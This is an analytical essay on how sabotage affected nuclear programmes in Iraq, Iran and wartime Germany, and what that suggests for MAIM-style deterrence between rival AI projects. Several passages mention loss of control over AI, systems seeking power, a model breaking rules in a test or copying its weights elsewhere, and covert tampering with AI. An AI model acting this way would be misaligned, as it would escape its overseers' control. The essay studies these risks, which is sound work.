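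Between 1981 and 1990 Iraq mainly hid and protected its work. It stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new programme grew at sites they did not know about. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities, and to construct buildings whose walls would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing, so that Iraq could rebuild quickly. These measures seem to have worked. Reiter considers the coalition's 1991 air strikes on the programme much less successful than the Osirak raid. *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, says that the extent of the hidden programme shocked inspectors after the war.

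### Iran after Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, probably American and Israeli, that targeted industrial equipment in Iran's enrichment programme. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet could explain why so many had apparently broken in a short time. But the IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway.

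The delay caused by the sabotage is hard to measure. Iran could replace a broken centrifuge if it had a spare, so losing 1,000 machines did not necessarily set it back much. The losses might have mattered more later if Iran was short of materials for new centrifuges.

Enrichment output is a better measure of the programme's pace. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. It quotes Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, who concluded that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down" in the enrichment rate.

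That tenfold growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but the worm may still have slowed it. The stockpile grew by an average of about 1,490 kilograms a year. If Stuxnet had cost Iran six months of production at that rate, the stockpile would otherwise have reached about 9,010 kilograms, or nearly 11 times its 2008 level instead of 10. A six-month delay would be hard to see in the totals for the first and last years.

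In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) analyses data on Iran's enrichment programme and doubts that the Stuxnet worm delayed it much. She calls the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and concludes that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran overall. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), her reason is that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have found, and so may have encouraged it to improve security. Iran also operated more centrifuges after the worm's discovery than before.

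Iran might have installed more centrifuges because it had decided to speed up, but it had been expanding the plant before Stuxnet too. Until Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, engineers at Natanz could reasonably have blamed the breakages on bad machines. Before then, Iran might have changed its plans in response to the failures, but not in response to a known attack.

Iran had already prepared for bombing. Reiter says that Iran, like Iraq and North Korea, learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal its facilities. Its Fordow enrichment plant lies deep inside a mountain near Qom. Western governments revealed the plant's existence in September 2009, before anyone had discovered Stuxnet, so Iran cannot have built it in response to the worm. Burying a plant offers little protection against malicious software, so hardening it against bombs may lead an attacker to use a computer worm instead, just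 as better computer security might lead the attacker back to bombs.

The expansion paused in November 2013, when Iran agreed to freeze parts of the programme during negotiations with six world powers. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment to 3.67 percent. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits.

The closest thing to an immediate acceleration came in April 2021, after an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within a week began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. The timing suggests retaliation, but Iran was also starting talks about reviving the 2015 agreement, and a stock of highly enriched uranium would have given it something to bargain with.

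### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. The American Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years.

The bombing left much uncertainty about the enriched uranium Iran had already produced. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel's bombing began. The estimate comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. That much uranium would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Destroying centrifuges slows further enrichment but doesn't remove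 uranium that has already gone through most of the process.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the bombing prevented the visit and that inspectors have never seen the plant. Diplomats suspect it is in tunnels under Isfahan, but the IAEA has not confirmed its location.

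After the strikes, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. By November 2025, inspectors had visited some undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report *آژانس*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again. In September 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, and the agency's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for not meeting its reporting obligations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

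Iran's position had hardened by November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out any access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that the request for inspections was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the purpose of the request, an inspection that shows what survived could help an attacker choose its next targets.

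The evidence about pace is thin. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. That is evidence against a rapid, visible recovery, but it doesn't show whether Iran is working elsewhere. A government that expects another attack on anything it rebuilds has a reason to leave the damaged sites alone, whether it has given up or moved its work underground. Libnanews points out that being unable to verify where the uranium is doesn't mean Iran has diverted it, and Iran denies that it wants a bomb.

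Braut-Hegghammer had warned of this problem in a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. She argued that an attack on a country with Iran's technical abilities could speed up its pursuit of a bomb, and could also drive the programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. By late 2026 much of the second prediction had come true, since outsiders could see far less of Iran's programme than before the strikes. Partly for that reason, it was still unclear whether the strikes had sped up Iran's pursuit of a bomb.

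### Germany and the heavy-water attacks

Germany's wartime nuclear project depended on heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons enough to sustain a reaction in natural uranium. Its main source was the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos with Allied support damaged the plant's production equipment and destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans resumed production within months. After American bombers attacked the plant in November 1943, the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying much of it in February 1944.

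The attacks delayed reactor experiments, but Germany had already decided against a large effort to build a bomb. By mid-1942, army officials and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, had concluded that a weapon would not be ready in time to affect the war. The project continued as research on a modest budget, while the United States began spending on an industrial scale. Germany had no large plant for enriching uranium, and its scientists had wrongly concluded that graphite, which the Americans used instead of heavy water, would not work well enough.

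German scientists made their last attempt at a working reactor in early 1945, in a cellar at Haigerloch in southern Germany. The reactor held about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and a similar weight of uranium, and it fell short of a self-sustaining reaction. More heavy water might have made it work, especially if rival German research groups had shared their uranium. Even then, one small reactor would have left Germany far from a bomb, so the sabotage may have prevented a successful experiment but probably did not prevent a weapon.

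The German response was limited too. After the first raid, the Germans strengthened the guard at Vemork, which may be why the Allies turned to bombers. After the bombing, the Germans tried to relocate production. The attacks did not lead to an expansion like Iraq's after 1981. Germany had already given the project low priority and was losing the war, so it had less reason and less ability to respond to sabotage by spending more.

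### What the histories reveal about accidents

Writers on these programmes mostly ask how soon a government could have had a bomb. Reiter's article and Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief compare staff, money, materials and secrecy before and after the strike on Osirak, but neither measures the risk of accidents. This leaves very little direct evidence on whether sabotage made accidents more or less likely.

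The IAEA calls its inspections "safeguards", but they account for uranium and don't test whether cooling systems work. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors therefore shows that its programme has become more secret, but doesn't by itself show that it has become more accident-prone.

Secrecy could still affect safety indirectly. Foreign technicians would have helped run the Osirak reactor and could have noticed faults. Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi scientist whom Reiter cites, wrote that flaws in the reactor's aluminium pipes would eventually have needed repairs costing about $25 million. Iraq's later, secret facilities had fewer outsiders to spot a problem or object to it.

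Although the strike removed outside supervision, it may have made a major accident less likely by pushing Iraq from reactors towards centrifuges. A large reactor contains intensely radioactive fuel that can overheat. A centrifuge plant cannot melt down, though it has serious dangers of its own, including toxic uranium gas. Without records of how Iraq ran its secret sites, nobody can say whether the change of technology affected safety more than the loss of supervision did.

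In June 1942, an accidental fire and explosion at Leipzig destroyed a German experimental assembly of uranium powder and heavy water. This was eight months before the commandos damaged Vemork, so it cannot have resulted from the attacks there. The accident shows that a small nuclear project could be dangerous without sabotage. A count of accidents after an attack is therefore meaningless without a count from before it.

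Sabotage can also cause an accident directly. If Stuxnet broke centrifuges, it made equipment at Natanz less safe to operate, whatever precautions Iran's managers chose. An attack on a working reactor could release radioactive material. Israel avoided this danger at Osirak by striking before the reactor began operating.

Hardening might have taken money or engineers away from preventing accidents. The launch-date calculation suggests that this lowers safety if safety work falls by a larger proportion than the overall pressure to finish. Applying that test to Fordow would require knowing what Iran gave up to build the tunnel there, not just that it paid for protection.

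### Why the cases are hard to generalise from

Governments attack programmes that look threatening, and those may be the ones most likely to grow anyway. Suppose that five of ten nuclear programmes are about to expand, and that attackers with good intelligence bomb three of those five. If the bombing has no effect, all three bombed programmes will expand, compared with only two of the seven others. A historian who compared the two groups might conclude that bombing makes programmes grow.

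The record of attacks can also hide threats that worked. If a government never starts a programme, or keeps it slow, because it fears an attack, there is no attack to study. We can therefore learn more from the histories about the effects of attacks than about the effects of threats, even though it is the threat that could make a project slow down in advance. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers countries that considered bombing a nuclear facility as well as those that bombed one, so it includes cases such as China, whose programme the United States considered attacking but left alone. It would still miss programmes that governments never started because they feared an attack.

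There are also few cases. In her 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer wrote that arguably only three attacks had been aimed narrowly at nuclear facilities: the raids on Vemork, the strike on Osirak, and Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. She suggested that the effect depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country with little nuclear technology may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process has the scientists and equipment to continue, and political interests that favor doing so. For countries in between, an attack could discourage the government or make it more determined.

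Syria seems to fit the first part of this pattern, since there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. Iraq fits the middle, where both outcomes are possible, so almost any Iraqi response would have fitted. Wars may also have affected what each country did. A civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and Iraq was fighting Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave Saddam a reason to want a bomb even if Israel had never attacked. Carpenter and Grufman note that Braut-Hegghammer cautioned against using Iraq to predict what another country would do.

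The attackers also feared a rival's success rather than a shared disaster. Israel bombed Osirak because it feared that Iraq would build a working bomb. Better engineering would have worried Israel more, so the strike gave Iraq no reason to take more care. Writers on AI who treat these attacks as precedents have to allow for this difference in motive.

Most of the attackers were not racing either. The United States had had nuclear weapons for decades when it bombed Iran, and most experts believe that Israel already had them in 1981. Both were trying to stop another country from catching up, and damaging their rivals' programmes did not change how carefully they built their own weapons.

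The Second World War came closer to a real race, because the Allies were building a bomb and feared that Germany would finish first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, visible damage to the laggard lets the leader take more care. But for most of the war the Allies did not know how far ahead they were, so they could not conclude from the damage at Vemork that it was safe to slow down. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb effort, continued at full speed. The United States was still at war with Japan, so it still had a reason to hurry.

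## Arguments, exercises and attacks concerning AI projects

A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears that the project will succeed, as Israel feared at Osirak, or that it will go wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten other states whether or not its builder kept control of it.

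### What MAIM predicts about pace and safety

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tries to use AI to dominate others should expect a rival to disable its project, so it holds back. The paper predicts a stalemate that delays superintelligence and prevents many of the accidents in which people lose control of AI.

The gain in safety comes from avoiding an open race, in which officials who find defeat unacceptable might tolerate a 10 percent or higher risk of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, more than 30,000 times lower.

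The paper says states should especially deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year. According to the paper, loss of control is highly likely if anyone attempts a recursion at full speed with the safeguards available in 2025.

For MAIM to work, states must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and seriously damage it. A state that holds back must also end up better off than one that races, so its rivals must leave it alone.

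Delaney estimates how likely the argument is to hold for a leading United States and a lagging China. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it carries out such attacks, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that the argument holds.

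Delaney's 25 percent is the chance that China's attacks delay the American project by six months or more and the United States then backs down. He describes it as the chance that AI development slows by at least six months, but his second step already includes a delay of that length, and the chance of reaching that step is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. In the remaining 17 percent of cases, the attacks delay the project but the United States carries on. That may be the worst outcome for safety, because the United States has lost part of its lead and still expects more attacks.

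### Whether holding back pays

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it destroyed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to this and other criticisms of MAIM.

An example with invented numbers shows why the objection matters. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to North, and South will destroy North's project 90 percent of the time if North races. Racing is worth 10 on average, so North races despite the threat if holding back would leave it with nothing, but holds back if it can keep its ordinary AI services and develop better ones slowly, and this is worth 30.

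The threat therefore works better if South attacks only the most dangerous projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly recommends that states distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that merely run consumer services. South's own conduct matters too. Delaney thinks that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, but that if China were worried enough to attack, it might also agree to limit its own development.

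Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can still be useful if a state races anyway. They propose that rivals start with mild interference and reserve the most severe threats for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. A state that refused to stop would then have a reason to choose a less risky method.

### Rushing to finish before an attack

The RAND political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that a state can escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival attacks, since it can then prevent the attack. That gives a threatened project a reason to choose the fastest method, which may be the recursion that MAIM is supposed to deter.

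A threat aimed at the fast method can remove that reason, but only if the method isn't too fast. Suppose North can attempt a recursion or use a slower method, supervised by people, that takes 24 months:

| Threat | Method | Hazard of attack per month | Time needed | Chance of finishing without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both methods | Recursion | 5% | 6 months | 74% |
| | Supervised | 5% | 24 months | 30% |
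| Aimed at recursion | Recursion | 30% | 6 months | 17% |
| | Supervised | 1% | 24 months | 79% |
| Aimed at a very fast recursion | Recursion | 30% | 2 weeks | 87% |
| | Supervised | 1% | 24 months | 79% |

Directing the threat of sabotage at recursion makes the supervised method the better choice, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend, unless the recursion takes only two weeks. In this example, the two methods are equally exposed to sabotage when the recursion takes about 24 days.

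Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take only days to weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that if a recursion proved too fast to serve as a red line, states could agree on an earlier one.

Barnett and Scher describe the same problem in terms of breakout time, the time a state needs to secretly advance its AI beyond the permitted level. Rivals have to detect and stop a project within that time. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout might be quick even with little computing power. States might then have to delete those systems, and it would be hard to prove that they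 had done so.

### Racing when rivals are close

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state can race to superintelligence without a significant risk of war only if its rivals do not realise what superintelligence would mean, do not know about the project, or believe that they can win the race themselves.

A rival will believe that only if the race is close, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, close races are also the most dangerous. A narrow gap may therefore make sabotage less likely but an accident more likely. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that racing pressures states to build superintelligence before they can adequately control it.

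Theft can also narrow the gap. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American AI model if it wanted to, and that doing so would keep China competitive and give it less reason to attack. A defender of MAIM suggests in a comment on their article that such theft is itself a kind of MAIM attack, because it reduces the leader's relative advantage. Theft may leave the victim less time to spend on safety.

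### Hiding the project

A state could also make its project hard to find. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might reject MAIM and instead promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for rivals to judge its progress or know where to strike. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements about what would provoke an attack.

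Researchers disagree about how well a state could hide an AI project. Katzke and Futerman think the scale of a superintelligence project would probably make secrecy impossible. Wildeford and Delaney think a state might keep one secret by building underground or spreading the computing over many sites. Barnett and Scher note that a large training run would be relatively easy to sabotage, but that rivals might get little warning if a dangerous system needed only a little more training of an existing model.

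Hiding AI projects also makes mistaken attacks more likely. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that wrongly believes a data centre is training its rival's most advanced system, perhaps because the rival has begun to conceal its work. The state may then fire missiles at the wrong building and risk nuclear war.

MAIM's supporters want the threat of sabotage to make projects more open. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states could use this threat as leverage to demand inspections, and that AI systems might one day carry these out and report only whether a facility was breaking the rules. A state that was following the rules could use such an inspection to prove that its data centres were not worth attacking.

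Until such inspections exist, states must rely on spying, which requires weak security. Barnett and Scher say security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing AI models but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage each other's projects. Delaney's policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race accordingly include avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security could help each side see that the other was going slowly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it would also let rivals steal ideas and catch up.

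### What hardening would cost

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that hardening would be too slow and expensive to defeat MAIM. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, or four and a half to seven and a half years if an ordinary one took 18 months. The total cost could rise to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for AI chips. Adding ten times as many chips later would be extremely difficult, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

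Developers also need chips for safety research and testing, so these costs could slow that work as well as development.

Protection against hackers may become much cheaper. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that an advanced project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software, until even a powerful state had trouble breaking in. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, which is the unstable situation the paper warns of. Both arguments about hardening could therefore be right, and together they weaken the case for MAIM.

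This could matter even if only some rivals lost their milder options. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres. It compares this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its rivals' fears.

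Mazarr recommends almost the reverse. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own so that no one could gain by striking first. In his view, nuclear peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, and MAIM inverts this by making the first strike routine.

The launch-date calculation helps explain the disagreement. Mazarr thinks that neither side could tell when the other had reached a dangerous point, so a strike might result from a misunderstanding. If careful projects are as likely to suffer such strikes as reckless ones, hardening a project against them removes a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to threaten the riskiest methods most. If they are right, making a project immune would remove a reason to be careful.

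### Slowing down and using the time

Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures for AI and rate the risks of each. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI development slow by threatening each other's projects. Their ratings for two of the risks are:

| Scenario | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|
| Countries agree to halt dangerous AI development | Low | Low |
| The US government races to build advanced AI | High | High |
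| Companies continue with little regulation | High | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | High |

On these ratings, loss of control is less likely under threats of sabotage than under either kind of racing, but war is more likely than under lightly regulated companies. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who openly prefer a halt. They don't rate the loss-of-control risk in "Threat of Sabotage" as low, partly because states that had somehow promised not to dominate each other might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

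The delay would also be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM could slow AI but probably not stop it, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. Eventually a state might be able to go beyond the current frontier without a huge data centre, which would leave its rivals with no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

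The value of those years depends on what researchers do with them. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a delay would give people more time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as intended. The paper also sets out a common argument for racing. Alignment researchers may need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI could slow alignment too. If both slowed by the same proportion, superintelligence would arrive later but might be no safer.

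MAIM could also change what kind of AI states build. According to the same paper, a state under constant threat might want AI that strongly favoured its own side, monitored rivals and could prevail over them. Designing AI to do this might encourage it to seek power, which would make it harder to control. States would probably want AI that favoured them even without MAIM, so the paper leaves the net effect on safety open.

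Delaney offers a way to compare these effects, which can be illustrated with invented probabilities. Suppose that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of being safe if the United States races. MAIM carries a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, valued at zero, and otherwise leads to a joint slowdown that raises the chance of safety to 70 percent. For someone who values a future shared with China 80 percent as much as one led by the United States, MAIM is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, slightly more than the 0.5 from racing. If the slowdown raises the chance of safety only to 60 percent, MAIM is worth 0.432 and racing is better. The safety case for MAIM therefore depends on the delay substantially improving alignment.

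### Tampering with an AI system

Unlike destroying a building, which visibly delays a project, covertly tampering with an AI system could leave the developer unsure whether it had been attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes some sabotage difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure.

Delaney suggests that if China merely claimed to have planted hidden flaws in American AI, the United States might not trust its own systems with sensitive military tasks. Developers might respond by testing more thoroughly, in which case the threat of sabotage would improve safety without any agreement between the two countries. But testing for an enemy's hidden changes may not reveal the AI's own undesirable goals, and real tampering could add dangers that the tests miss, so a system may be more dangerous even if its developer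 takes more care.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what usually happened in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included some people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

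In the games, the companies usually raced each other. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments sometimes took strong action on safety early on, then turned to other goals. When teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common.

Sabotage was common too. Cyberattacks were widespread, especially for espionage, and teams very often stole AI models or research secrets. Teams often split into national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Players sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan, which could interrupt the supply of chips. These interruptions slowed AI development and made the world less stable but didn't stop the race.

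These results are discouraging for MAIM. The losers often attacked, as MAIM predicts, but the prospect of attack generally didn't prevent a race. The attacks came late, when the winner was about to deploy. In the calculation with the race formula, a late attack is especially dangerous because the side that takes over may have neglected safety.

The evidence is weak, though. Three facilitators who had helped design the game drew the findings from their recollections and from notes on some of the games. The findings are patterns the three agreed on, not counts of what players did. The design also encouraged racing, since companies would pull ahead unless governments regulated them or planned for what was coming. Players had no real country to lose, so they may have been more willing to start a war than actual leaders would be.

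The findings also don't show why companies neglected safety. Companies were competing with each other as well as facing possible attacks, and competition alone could explain the neglect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could separate the two causes by running some games in which nobody could sabotage or attack an AI project, and comparing how companies in each version divided their resources between progress and safety.

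### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged at least three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Halverson reports in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to a site in Bahrain damaged it. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage in some cases.

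AWS divides each region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes badly affected two of the three zones in the Emirates. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April. AWS said that damage across several zones in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

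Separate zones work well against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03 percent. But the failures are no longer unrelated if an attacker can reach all three zones. Spreading an AI project over several sites therefore protects it best if some of them are beyond the attacker's reach.

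After the first damage in Bahrain, AWS responded mainly by advising customers to move their work to other regions, and most had done so before the second zone failed. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that AWS still couldn't restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates. The company was replacing damaged equipment in the Emirates and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

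The Emirates also began revising plans for a major AI data-centre project. According to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, the options included spreading the project over several sites, building underground and making structures blast-resistant. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) quotes a consultant who recommended contracts that would let operators move critical AI systems to allied countries within minutes. The Abu Dhabi company G42 was already building data centres on other continents, but had not planned them as protection against attacks in the Gulf.

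Iran was retaliating in a war, not acting as a competitor trying to slow Amazon's AI research. Nothing in the reports suggests that AWS could have avoided the strikes by developing AI more slowly or testing it better. The danger to the owners was therefore unconditional, and they responded by moving and considering hardening. The reports describe lost data and interrupted services, including some banking operations, but no change in AI testing.

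The strikes do weaken one objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney argued that states regard missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable but treat training AI as normal. Iran has now attacked data centres from the air, but it was already at war. Delaney separately suggested that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun, for example over Taiwan. The Gulf strikes support that view, but they don't show that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

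### Security and safety inside AI companies

If threats of sabotage crowd out safety, we would expect AI companies to move staff, money or computing power from safety to security. Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to take resources from research and development, but they give no example of a company where this has happened. In September 2025 they described security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax", which suggests that few companies had given up much to protect themselves against foreign states.

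A cut in safety work wouldn't by itself show that sabotage was responsible, because companies have other reasons to make such cuts, including competition for customers. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to its team working on the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. The paper doesn't connect the broken promise to foreign threats.

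Security spending can also rise for other reasons. A company may tighten security because one of its own AI systems broke the rules during a test. That work is part of safety because it is meant to contain a dangerous system, whereas defences against sabotage are meant to keep outsiders away. Some measures do both. Limiting access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can stop a foreign spy from stealing the model and make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. To find out whether defence against sabotage had crowded out safety, a researcher would need to know why the company changed its budget as well as by how much.

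Security can be expensive, and it can also make a company lose researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. It argues that trying to keep out the most capable foreign states could take years and drive many of these researchers abroad. If alignment researchers were among those who left, a company could lose safety expertise even if it didn't cut its safety budget.
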